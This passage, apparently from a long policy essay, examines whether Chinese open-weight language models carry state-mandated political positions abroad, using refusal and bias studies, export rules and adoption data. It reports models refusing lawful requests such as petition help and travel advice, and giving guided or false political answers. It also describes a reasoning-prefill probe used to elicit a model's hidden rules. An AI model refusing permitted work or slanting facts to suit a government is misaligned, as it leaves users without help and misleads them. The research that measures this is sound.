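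Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, sees a different strategy, which she compares to the Chinese company Huawei's expansion in telecommunications. China gives away the weights and sells the products and services around them, so that other countries come to depend on it. This dependence is deliberate and could give China considerable power, but creating it doesn't require the mandate. A model that helped anyone organise a petition in Dalian would create the same dependence, and perhaps more, since some foreign buyers would trust it more.

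### An unsettled policy on release

Webster does not read Xi's July speech as a firm commitment to open weights, as some observers did. The first of Xi's four views on international AI development was about openness, but the second called for greater awareness of risk and for "security and controllability". The 2023 Measures also pair development with security. Webster thinks the government is embracing both open models and control and has not decided how to balance them. He expects officials to restrict releases only if they see security risks that they cannot reduce by other means and that outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* likewise argues that the official phrase "open source" is vague enough to let the state withdraw models from open source later.

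Cheung and Wang think that policy is further along, with Beijing converging on "tiered governance", in which companies would release basic models freely, submit advanced ones to a security review and keep the most sensitive in China. They acknowledge that, as of August, only legal scholars and party media were discussing the idea, and no legislation supported it. But commerce officials had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

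The draft export controls of October 2026 give some support to both readings. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The law firm Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the main thresholds. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts four recent Chinese models above the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3, and none that had reached the computing threshold by 20 October.

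The draft makes large exceptions for open technology. It exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, so it would not affect copies of Kimi K3's weights that people have already downloaded. For new open-source releases, the commerce ministry proposes automatic licences. It also promises extra help with technology exports that members of the new Shanghai organisation need for joint projects, according to the ministry's statement as reproduced in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* by IT之家, a Chinese technology news site.

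One part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October and requires companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Within a week, a state media account reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of both the controls and the registration duty as unsettled.

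The thresholds that Akin describes cover size, computing power, capability, sensitive data and uses such as writing malicious code, but not a model's political answers. This is modest evidence against projection, because a state that valued exported models for their political content might be expected to protect that content when deciding what may leave. But registration also involves officials more closely in each major release. They would find it harder to describe the exports as purely private decisions, and they now have an occasion to ask whether a company could publish a version without the political training.

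### What intent changes in the argument

If China claimed jurisdiction over outsiders, that would directly contradict premise 2 and be nearly enough to make the argument. Deliberately projecting its values abroad would damage a defender's case almost as much, because China would be acting on another people's common life. It would also conflict with the Chinese government's stated opposition to using AI to manipulate public opinion.

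A side effect is easier to defend, because self-determination may include permission to act at home without answering for every consequence abroad. The argument then depends on premise 4.

Intent makes no difference to premise 3. The student in Nairobi gets the same refusal whether an official intended it or never thought of her. A lack of intent also does not give the state authority over her, although it may make the state less blameworthy.

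Officials may also know about an effect without intending it, and how much they have to answer for depends on what they would have to give up to prevent it. If companies could cheaply publish a version without the political training, allowing the effect to continue would begin to look like a choice. If that version would soon circulate in Dalian and defeat the mandate there, the state would have a reason to block it that concerns its own territory, and the defender's position would be considerably stronger.

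The public evidence best fits the view that exported models spread state-mandated values abroad as a side effect, which the state permits and may welcome. Critics should therefore argue from that assumption, because the evidence does not establish that the state intends a propaganda campaign.

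## Which official positions are built into the released models

Chinese rules give companies a reason to train their models to follow official positions. Only tests of the models can show whether companies have done so and whether the resulting behavior is in the weights that anyone can download. These are the first two conditions of premise 3.

### Four kinds of political behaviour

People who say that a model carries a government's "values" may mean any of four things. Suppose the student in Nairobi asks about the mass detention of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang, in western China. She might get a refusal, or a guided answer that dwells on new roads and rising incomes in Xinjiang and mentions detention only as a foreign allegation. She might also get an answer that there is no evidence the camps existed. That is a false statement of fact, and it is worth counting separately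 from other guided answers because she can check it. Finally, the model's answers may reflect a moral or political preference, such as putting social order ahead of individual freedom, which could affect its advice about a dispute at a Kenyan school as easily as its account of Xinjiang.

Researchers usually measure only one or two of these. Counting refusals would miss a model that answered every question by repeating the official line, and a test of general political preferences could miss one that was balanced on everything except Taiwan.

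### Refusals and errors about Chinese politics

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that the Chinese government had blocked, and events that censors had removed from social media. Pan and Xu asked each model every question once in each of 100 conversations, though they ran fewer conversations with Baidu's Ernie Bot at some settings.

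BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

Pan and Xu also counted answers that missed the main points of the correct one. The rate ranged from about 8 to 22 per cent for the Chinese models and from 6 to 10 per cent for OpenAI's. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Another reply, about internet censorship, left out the Great Firewall, the government's blocking system, and praised the government for managing the internet lawfully. The count includes both false answers and answers slanted in the government's favour. It probably also includes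 guesses by models trained on little text about a given dissident.

Pan and Xu tested two explanations other than regulation for the Chinese models' higher refusal rates. The first was the Chinese-language text used in training, which should make models refuse mainly when the question is in Chinese. All the models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The second was that the Chinese models were weaker or more timid, in which case they should also do badly on harmless questions. But on 30 less sensitive questions, the Chinese models refused far less often, and their gap with the American models shrank.

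Neither check rules out censored training data. Chinese censors have spent decades removing material about sensitive events from the web, so a model trained on what remains would have the least information about the subjects in the test. Pan and Xu's list of refusal phrases includes "I do not know", so they could have counted a lack of information as a refusal. That lack would still result from state control of information, but not from the AI rules, which are the subject of premise 3.

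ChatGLM, which refused least, is based on a version released before the 2023 Measures took effect. This is some evidence that the rules led to refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain the difference just as well. Pan and Xu warn that their study is observational and does not show that regulation caused the refusals.

The study's age is another limit. Seven of the nine models date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o represent 2025. Pan and Xu also queried the models through APIs, so a filter on the service, rather than the model itself, could have produced some of the refusals.

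Refusals can also extend to non-political questions. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall. They suggest the cause may have been nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

### The same request in another country

The Dalian petition that Kimi declined to support came from an experiment designed to distinguish political restriction from general caution. Liu and colleagues wrote 216 requests for lawful, non-violent help on 18 policy topics. The requests came in sets of three, with one about China, one about a foreign democracy and one about an invented place. Within each set, only the names of the cities and the government differed. The table shows the share of English-language requests that the models refused.

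| Models | China | Foreign country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four US models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher when the request concerned China, compared with a difference of about 23 points for the American models. General caution about protests does not explain the Chinese models' result, because it would lead a model to refuse wherever the protest took place. The presence of a place name does not explain it either, because the Chinese models treated invented towns much like foreign ones.

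The refusals also depended on what the user wanted to do. Across all three settings, the Chinese models refused 54 per cent of requests to organise people in support of a government policy, but only 24 per cent of requests to write in support of one. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerated much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action.

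The models were less tolerant than those censors, refusing 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Misclassification does not seem to explain the refusals, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models only to classify the requests, three of the four correctly labelled 95 per cent of such criticism as non-mobilising. The fourth, ByteDance's Doubao, refused to classify most of the requests about organising people in China. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse broadly because they face worse consequences for letting something forbidden through than for blocking something harmless. That would fit rules that ban content harmful to "social stability" without defining the term.

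The experiment does not show that Chinese models are generally more restrictive about politics. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared requests for help with political harms, such as manipulating an election, with requests for help with other harms. The gap in refusals between the Chinese models and the others was 18 points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the possible ways to split the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when they removed two permissive American models. The place-name result does not have this weakness, because it compares each model's answers with its own answers about other places.

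The more serious limit for premise 3 is that service filters may account for part of the 86 per cent, because Liu and colleagues counted a block by a provider's content review as a refusal. They also tested two small open-weight models, which refused 37 per cent of requests about China and 22 per cent of the others. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the pattern extends beyond hosted services, but this is weak evidence because the figures average a Chinese model with an American one.

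### What the downloaded weights do

Running a model on independent machines removes the developer's filters, so any official positions that remain in its answers must come from the weights or from something the tester added.

The clearest early case is DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, *R1dacted* ran R1's weights locally and found that the censorship was in the model as well as in DeepSeek's own product. R1 therefore meets the second condition of premise 3.

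The best evidence on Kimi comes from the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues put the same questions to two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. One was the downloadable model, run on Hugging Face without internet access, and the other was the chatbot with web search on Moonshot's website for international users.

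The downloadable model followed official positions more closely than the website did. Its answers about human rights in Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom read like government statements. The website gave balanced answers on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, and cited sources such as Human Rights Watch. On some other questions, including China's international reputation, the website began an answer from foreign sources, then stopped and showed a refusal message. A filter on the service seems to have cut these answers off. An algorithm that Moonshot registered with the Chinese internet regulator in 2024 blocks answers when it detects "illegal and harmful information".

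Web search probably explains most of the difference, as Colville and colleagues also think, because it gave the chatbot foreign reports to summarise. Moonshot may also have trained the website's version further. The difference therefore doesn't show that the company trained a freer model for foreigners. A fair comparison would give search to both versions or to neither.

But the result for the downloadable model does not depend on that comparison. Official positions can appear in its answers even when the prompt doesn't mention China. When Colville and colleagues asked it in English about organising protests across borders, without naming a country, it replied with the requirements of Chinese law.

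The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model and reached a milder conclusion. It asked a set of questions and measured what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points the model agreed with on average. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI called the model "highly censored" in Chinese but relatively uncensored in the other three languages.

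These findings and the official-sounding English answers that Colville and colleagues collected may both be right, though they seem to conflict. A model can repeat the official line on Xinjiang and Taiwan and still have a low average across a wide set of questions. Colville and colleagues asked a small number of pointed questions, repeated them up to three times when an answer seemed doubtful, and described the replies without calculating rates. Their work shows what guided answers look like, while CAISI's figures better indicate how often they occur. CAISI is an agency of a government that competes with China, but that rivalry can hardly explain its low figure for English.

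Whether CAISI's figures describe Kimi's weights depends on how it ran the model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI explains that it downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's models and ran them on its own servers, and that its results might differ from those of the developers' APIs. If it ran Kimi the same way, the difference between Chinese and English is in the weights.

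The company hosting a model can affect test results. Colville and colleagues asked one version of DeepSeek-R1 to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, and found that the mix of stock replies and detailed answers varied by host. Some hosts run altered versions of a model or use different settings, so a single odd reply from one host is weak evidence about the weights.

False statements also appear in open models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reported that researchers received a reply from an open DeepSeek model stating that there was no evidence that Uyghur detention camps existed. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate party narratives as American reference models did. Neither finding shows how common such statements are, because the first is a single reply and the second is a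 ratio, which could be high even if the statements were rare.

### How versions differ

Two models from the same company can behave very differently. Colville and colleagues found that a small Qwen2.5 model, which developers around the world have used as a base for their own models, was fairly open. It could discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre in several languages, although it followed the party line on human rights in Tibet and tended to play down criticism of China. A later Qwen3 model refused questions that Qwen2.5 had answered, and its refusals often used the language of official statements.

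Alibaba may have trained the newer model more strictly as China's testing rules became more detailed. But the Qwen3 model was also larger, and Colville and colleagues had no access to Alibaba's training records. Still, the comparison shows that a Chinese company could release a popular model with fairly light political restrictions.

Comparing DeepSeek's models gives a better clue to where the restrictions come from. Colville and colleagues found almost no guidance in R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. They found some of the strongest guidance in R1-0528, a later version of R1. Since both come from the same base model, the difference suggests that post-training added much of the guidance. If missing training data were the whole explanation, R1-Zero should have shown the same gaps. This is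 the best available evidence that developers teach official positions during post-training, but it doesn't show whether they do so because the law requires it.

Colville and colleagues also tried to expose the training directly. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the researchers wrote the start of a Qwen3 model's reasoning themselves. Their text mentioned the model's "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and began a numbered list of rules. The model completed the list with rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism.

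This list is weaker evidence of what Alibaba taught the model than they assume, because a language model continues whatever text it receives, and this text already assumed special rules about China. The list may reflect the model's training, or it may only be a plausible continuation of the text. Repeating the exercise with "France" in place of "China" would help show which.

There is less evidence about models released in 2026. Liu and colleagues tested Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, but only through APIs. CAISI did run GLM-5.2 from its weights, but it measured refusals on hacking and dangerous biology, not politics. Developers are still under legal pressure, so similar restrictions probably persist in newer weights. But behavior changed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, so a new model may not behave like the last one.

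### Differences between languages

One might expect a Chinese model to follow the official line most closely in Chinese, because most of its users at home speak Chinese. CAISI's results for Kimi fit that expectation, and so do Pan and Xu's refusal rates.

The pattern is less consistent in the place-name experiment. In English, the Chinese models' refusal rate was 62 percentage points higher for requests about China than for requests about foreign countries. In Chinese, the gap was only 18 points. Part of the reason is that 23 per cent of the models' political answers in Chinese gave heavily qualified help or steered the user elsewhere without openly refusing, compared with 2 per cent in English. When Liu and colleagues counted those answers as failures to help, the gap in Chinese rose to 32 points, still about half the gap in English.

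Colville and colleagues found that Qwen3 strongly defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when asked in English, but cited criticism from Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch when asked in Thai and Hindi. The researchers have no firm explanation. Alibaba may have done more political training in English than in Thai, or the model may have learned about Xinjiang from different sources in each language.

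*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) reports a similar result. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan's status in Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided certain phrases. One DeepSeek model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests a more pointed explanation, that developers deliberately tuned the models to spread Chinese government narratives to English speakers.

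The test is too small to support that claim, which, if true, would be evidence that China is projecting its values abroad on purpose. A single question accounts for Kimi's difference. Ko also wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which are standard in Taiwan but not in mainland China, and this may have steered the models towards Taiwanese sources.

Outsiders' exposure depends on the language they use. On CAISI's figures, a Canadian in Vancouver who writes to Kimi in Chinese would encounter the party's talking points more than three times as often as the student in Nairobi who writes in English. Neither would see the difference without asking the same question in another language.

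### Opinions and wider values

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) tested whether political bias appears in the kinds of writing people usually ask models for, such as letters, reports and novel plots. The study combined 60 issues from American and Chinese news coverage, half about each country, with 100 ordinary writing requests. With three ways of framing each issue and two languages, this made 36,000 requests per model. Another model, checked against human judgments, then classified each text by how favourable it was. The table shows the share of texts on issues about China that were entirely favourable.

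| Model | Request in English | Request in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0% | 22.1% |
| Llama-3.3 (US) | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3% | 29.5% |

In English, the Chinese models did not appear to speak for the government. Qwen-3 wrote entirely favourable texts about as often as the American models did. About a third of DeepSeek-V3's texts were mostly or entirely critical, roughly the same share as for GPT-4o-mini. Refusals were also rare. Even in Chinese, Qwen-3 refused only 5.3 per cent of the requests about China, probably because a request for a report on technology policy is less sensitive than a question about a jailed activist.

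The differences on some subjects were larger than these averages. The Chinese models were more favourable or neutral than the American ones on the treatment of Uyghurs, control over Tibet, censorship of entertainment and Chinese cyber-espionage. They were also more critical of American influence abroad.

The American models became much more favourable to China when they wrote in Chinese, although no Chinese value mandate governed their training. Across all 60 issues, changing the language shifted the models' stance slightly more than changing the country of origin did. Some of the pro-China tilt in the models' Chinese responses therefore probably comes from Chinese-language text in general. The state may still be part of the cause, because Chinese censorship and state media have shaped much of that text. But China's AI rules can explain at most the additional tilt in the Chinese models.

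Lim and Röttger measured each text's stance on a particular issue, not a general moral outlook. To find out whether a model had absorbed a broad ideal such as harmony, one of the core socialist values, a researcher would need to ask about matters unrelated to China, such as whether a son should give up his career to care for his parents. None of the studies above does this. The nearest evidence is a 2026 study by Peng and colleagues, which Ko summarises. It tested the politics of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, and found that most leaned left or centre-left.

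On this evidence, the released models carry mainly restrictions and official positions on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. The student in Nairobi is much more likely to notice them when she asks about Xinjiang than when she asks how to settle a dispute at her school.

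## Who uses the models outside China

The third condition of premise 3 is that people outside China use the weights. They clearly do, but it is hard to find out how many there are, where they are and what they use the models for, because nobody has to report running an open-weight model. A company in Toronto can download a model once, copy it to a hundred machines and serve millions of customers, and the only public trace will be that one download.

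Researchers therefore rely on five indirect measures: downloads, the number of derivative models, the volume of text the models process, known adoption by firms and governments, and the number of people who read the output. They have the least data on the last measure, which matters most to the argument.

### Downloads

Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers' models accounted for 17.1 per cent of all downloads from Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, slightly more than the American share of 15.8 per cent. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share over the past year at 41 per cent.

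Much of that increase may come from differences in which models were counted. The study behind the 17.1 per cent figure also found that China had 44.2 per cent of downloads of popular new models. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports this second figure. According to Hugging Face, about half of all downloads are of models with no clear home country. If China had 41 per cent of all downloads, the United States and all other countries would share less than a tenth, so the 41 per cent probably covers a narrower set of models.

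People and programs downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.045 billion times from Hugging Face in roughly the first seven months of 2026, compared with 418 million times for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body. Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google* gives a figure of 3 billion in six months. CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, which would explain the difference.

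None of these numbers measures how many people use the models. Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. Programmers often set up automatic tests that fetch a model on every run, and they tend to choose a tiny model because it loads quickly. Lambert and Brand's figures for total downloads up to 23 May 2026 show the effect.

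| Model | Parameters | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 2 billion | 206.8 million |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 108 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 24.8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 1 trillion | 11.7 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 3.8 million |

Qwen3-0.6B is small enough to run on a phone and is a poor source of information about history or politics. It still has 108 million downloads, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-R1, the model that alarmed investors around the world in January 2025. Some of those downloads must come from people with a real use for a small model, but nobody can tell how many.

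This matters for premise 3 because the best evidence of official positions in the weights comes from large models, such as R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The small Qwen2.5 model that Colville and colleagues tested answered fairly openly. Download totals therefore mostly reflect small models, which researchers know least about and people are least likely to ask about Xinjiang.

Downloads can also understate use, as with the company in Toronto. Lambert and Brand find the same trend in the other available measures, so the Chinese lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

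### Derivative models

In September 2025, models built on Chinese ones made up 63 per cent of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Lambert and Brand put the share at 70 per cent in February 2026, with almost all of those models based on Qwen.

By the end of November 2026, developers had built more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in August (Fortune, 2026). The gap may come from different definitions. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* notes that Alibaba's total can include quantised versions, whose weights are stored less precisely so that they run on cheaper hardware. Quantising a model involves no new training, so it would probably have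 little effect on the model's political behaviour.

A derivative is better evidence of serious interest than a download, because making one takes work. But few derivatives are widely used. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese account of Hugging Face's summer report, says that 85.6 per cent of all public models on the site have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total.

The percentages also do not show where the derivatives were made. Each derivative counts toward the country of its base model, so a version of Qwen made in Shanghai counts the same as one made in Nairobi. Lambert and Brand identify the base model from a label on the derivative's page, so they miss derivatives that lack this label.

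### Volume of text

Developers who don't want to run a model themselves can use OpenRouter, a service that passes their requests to many models. It publishes how many tokens, or fragments of words, each model processes. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open models rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. They had data only for the ten most-used open models each month. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models of any kind on OpenRouter were Chinese open-weight models, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

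Token counts measure how much text models process, so an automatic test that loads a model without prompting it doesn't add to them. They also give a different picture of which models are used most. Qwen dominates downloads, but DeepSeek's models processed 31.1 per cent of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026. Xiaomi's models processed another 27.2 per cent, mostly through one released only the month before. Because shares change this quickly, a political test of one year's leading model may be a poor guide to the models people use the next year.

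OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and its figures leave out everyone who uses an app such as ChatGPT directly or runs a model on their own machines. *La nouvelle route de la soie ?*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, cites OpenRouter data for the claim that Chinese models account for nearly 30 per cent of the world's AI use, but the data cannot support that claim. Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people read a model's output, because a program rewriting its own code overnight can process more text than all the pupils in a school, and nobody may read most of it.

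### American companies

The most detailed account of adoption by named firms comes from a joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They reported in November 2026 that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is hard to track. The committees' Republican chairs regard the trend as a threat and want to restrict it, and the committees studied three companies closely rather than surveying a sample. But the details came from the companies, which had little reason to exaggerate their use of Chinese models to Congress.

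Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months.

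The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. In March 2026 it released a model called Composer 2 and disclosed only afterwards that it had built the model on Kimi, according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

Airbnb's 80,000 daily exchanges are the closest figure to a count of people reached. That is about 29 million exchanges a year, though one guest may account for several. No comparable figure exists for all Chinese models, and sales figures cannot substitute for one because Airbnb and DoorDash have paid the Chinese developers nothing.

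Many developers who use open models have not put one into a finished product or service. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79 per cent of developers in Mozilla's 2026 survey used open models, Chinese or not. Of those users, 51 per cent had put one into a finished product or service, compared with 63 per cent of the users of closed models.

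### Public projects in Asia, and developers in poorer countries

Some governments have funded models built on Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the base for Sea-Lion, its flagship language model for Southeast Asian languages. In Japan, the e-commerce company Rakuten received public support for Rakuten AI 3.0, which it built on a DeepSeek model. Both projects aim to give a country or region a model suited to its language and needs, starting from weights that Chinese companies trained under Chinese rules.

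These cases are few, but they matter to the argument because a national model may end up in schools and government offices, where people have less choice about using it than the customers of a private firm that picks Qwen. Chinese positions may or may not survive the further training, and the outcome may differ between the two.

Evidence about Africa and most of Southeast Asia is thinner, and much of it concerns what companies offer rather than what people use. Business Standard reports that Alibaba sells access to Qwen through its cloud service to businesses in both regions. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Neither source gives user numbers. Mozilla's survey divides its answers among eight regions, none of which is Africa.

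The student in Nairobi is therefore a plausible user, but nobody knows how many people like her there are. If her university rents a Chinese model through a Chinese cloud company, that company's service filters may also affect the answers she gets, but premise 3 does not cover them.

### Why they choose Chinese models

The House committees attribute adoption to low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best American systems. Jones reports that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called Qwen "fast and cheap".

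The Chinese model GLM-5.2 has a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网. On one software engineering test, the newer GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Fable 5 solved 70 per cent at $13.41. A company that needs competent code has an obvious reason to choose the cheaper model. The choice is different in scientific research, because most open models scored below 10 per cent on a test where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent.

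Licence terms also affect who uses the models. Alibaba allowed only research use of some of its 2024 models, but it released Qwen3 under a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and resell it, and DeepSeek released R1 on similar terms. A small company can therefore use these models without signing a contract, paying a fee or asking permission. The House committees warn that the terms are tightening, since some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

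For a developer working in Thai or Swahili, the languages a model supports may matter more than its price. Alibaba says Qwen3 supports 119 languages, and developers need less training material of their own if a model already works to some degree in their language.

The last reason is control over data and access. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send patients' records to another company, in China or anywhere else. The House committees accept that Airbnb and DoorDash greatly reduced the risk of sending user data to China by running the models in the United States. A downloaded model also cannot be withdrawn, whereas American restrictions briefly cut off access to Fable 5 for people outside the United States in the summer of 2026. Clubic adds that closed American models require a credit card, a subscription and a connection to American servers, which can be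 obstacles in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America.

None of these reasons concerns the models' politics. Adopters seem to treat the official positions as irrelevant to their work or as a defect worth tolerating given the price. Whether choosing a model for these reasons means consenting to its values is a question for premise 4.

### Where politics comes up

The official positions hardly matter for many of these uses. The three companies in the House report used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). A programmer using Composer 2 to find a fault in a payment system won't encounter the Communist Party's view of Tibet, and neither will a DoorDash manager checking stock.

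Routine work sometimes raises political questions. A programmer might ask for a list of countries for an online form, and the model's answer depends on whether and how it lists Taiwan. An Airbnb guest might ask the assistant about rules for visitors to Taipei. But such requests are rare, and the company can check for them.

General chatbots, search tools and educational software are different, because their users ask about anything. A pupil who uses a homework helper to write about the Tiananmen Square protests depends on the model for facts and for which facts matter. She is less able than a journalist or a historian to notice what a guided answer omits. Web search can reduce the problem, as it seems to have done on Moonshot's website, but a cheap tutoring app that works offline can't use it.

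None of the five measures separates these uses, so two billion downloads could include many homework helpers or very few. Many people outside China use the weights, and in that sense the third condition of premise 3 holds. But the number who use them for questions on which the Chinese state has a position is unknown, and probably much smaller than the headline figures suggest.

### Products that do not name their base model

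Some of those people cannot know that they are using a Chinese model. The House committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without saying where it came from.

Standard open licences usually allow a company to use a model without telling its customers which one it is. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for R1, requires anyone who passes on a copy to include the original copyright notice. But a company that runs the model on its own servers and sends its customers only the answers has not passed on a copy, so it does not have to give them the notice. If it does distribute the weights, the notice may be in a file that only programmers read.

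Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 requires attribution from products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. This requirement would cover a very large consumer app but not a tutoring service with 50,000 pupils.

The nationality of a model's publisher doesn't reliably show where the model came from either. 腾讯科技 reports that American organisations released open models with more than 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026, and that most of these were adaptations of Chinese models. Many were only compressed or converted to run on particular chips, and their makers may well have named the original. But a school that buys a finished product several steps down the supply chain sees only the seller's brand. If the product doesn't answer a pupil's question about a petition in Dalian, she may blame the school, the seller or her own wording,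 and have no reason to consider Chinese law as a cause.

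## What remains after developers abroad modify the models

The student in Nairobi may never use Kimi or Qwen as released. She may instead use a product whose developer has trained a Chinese model further, used one to train a different model, or tried to remove the political restrictions. The last condition of premise 3 is that the mandate's influence survives such changes.

What remains may differ depending on how developers modify the model. Further training starts from the Chinese model's weights, so anything the new training data doesn't affect may remain. In distillation, the student model has its own weights and learns only from the teacher model's outputs. A developer who tries to remove restrictions will probably remove the ones she knows to look for.

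### Japanese models built on Qwen

The best count of what remains after further training comes from Japan. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025) identified 19 open models that six companies in Japan had built on Qwen or DeepSeek by the end of July 2025. The study tested four Japanese derivatives of Qwen alongside 17 Chinese models and four of Meta's Llama models.

Ito and Takaguchi took 300 of the 2,100 questions in a practice test that a Chinese standards institute and Fudan University published in 2024 to accompany the safety requirements for AI services. They chose 100 questions each on overthrowing the state, harming its security or image, and splitting the nation. They asked each of the 25 models all 300 questions in Chinese and told it to answer in Chinese. They then searched the 7,500 answers for phrases that signal a refusal, such as "cannot answer", or a reservation,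 such as "as an AI language model".

| Group | Average share of answers with a refusal or reservation | Individual models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 Chinese models | 40.7% | from 0% to 67.0% |
| 4 Japanese derivatives of Qwen | 11.7% | 0%, 0%, 11.0%, 35.7% |
| 4 Llama models | 5.8% | 0%, 0.3%, 1.3%, 21.3% |

The four derivatives differed so much that their average describes none of them well. Two never refused or hedged, one refused or hedged in about a ninth of its answers, and one in more than a third. The nine original Qwen models in the test did so in 29.7 to 67.0 per cent of their answers, so only the last derivative still behaved like a Qwen model on this measure.

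The Llama average is just as misleading, because almost all of it comes from Llama 2 13B. No Chinese mandate shaped that model, yet its score of 21.3 per cent is nearly twice that of the third Japanese derivative. Any cautious model would tend to avoid some of the questions, such as how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with a public collection of prompts on subjects sensitive in China. OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of them, and many were requests for something harmful. A score of 11 per cent is therefore not evidence of Chinese influence by itself.

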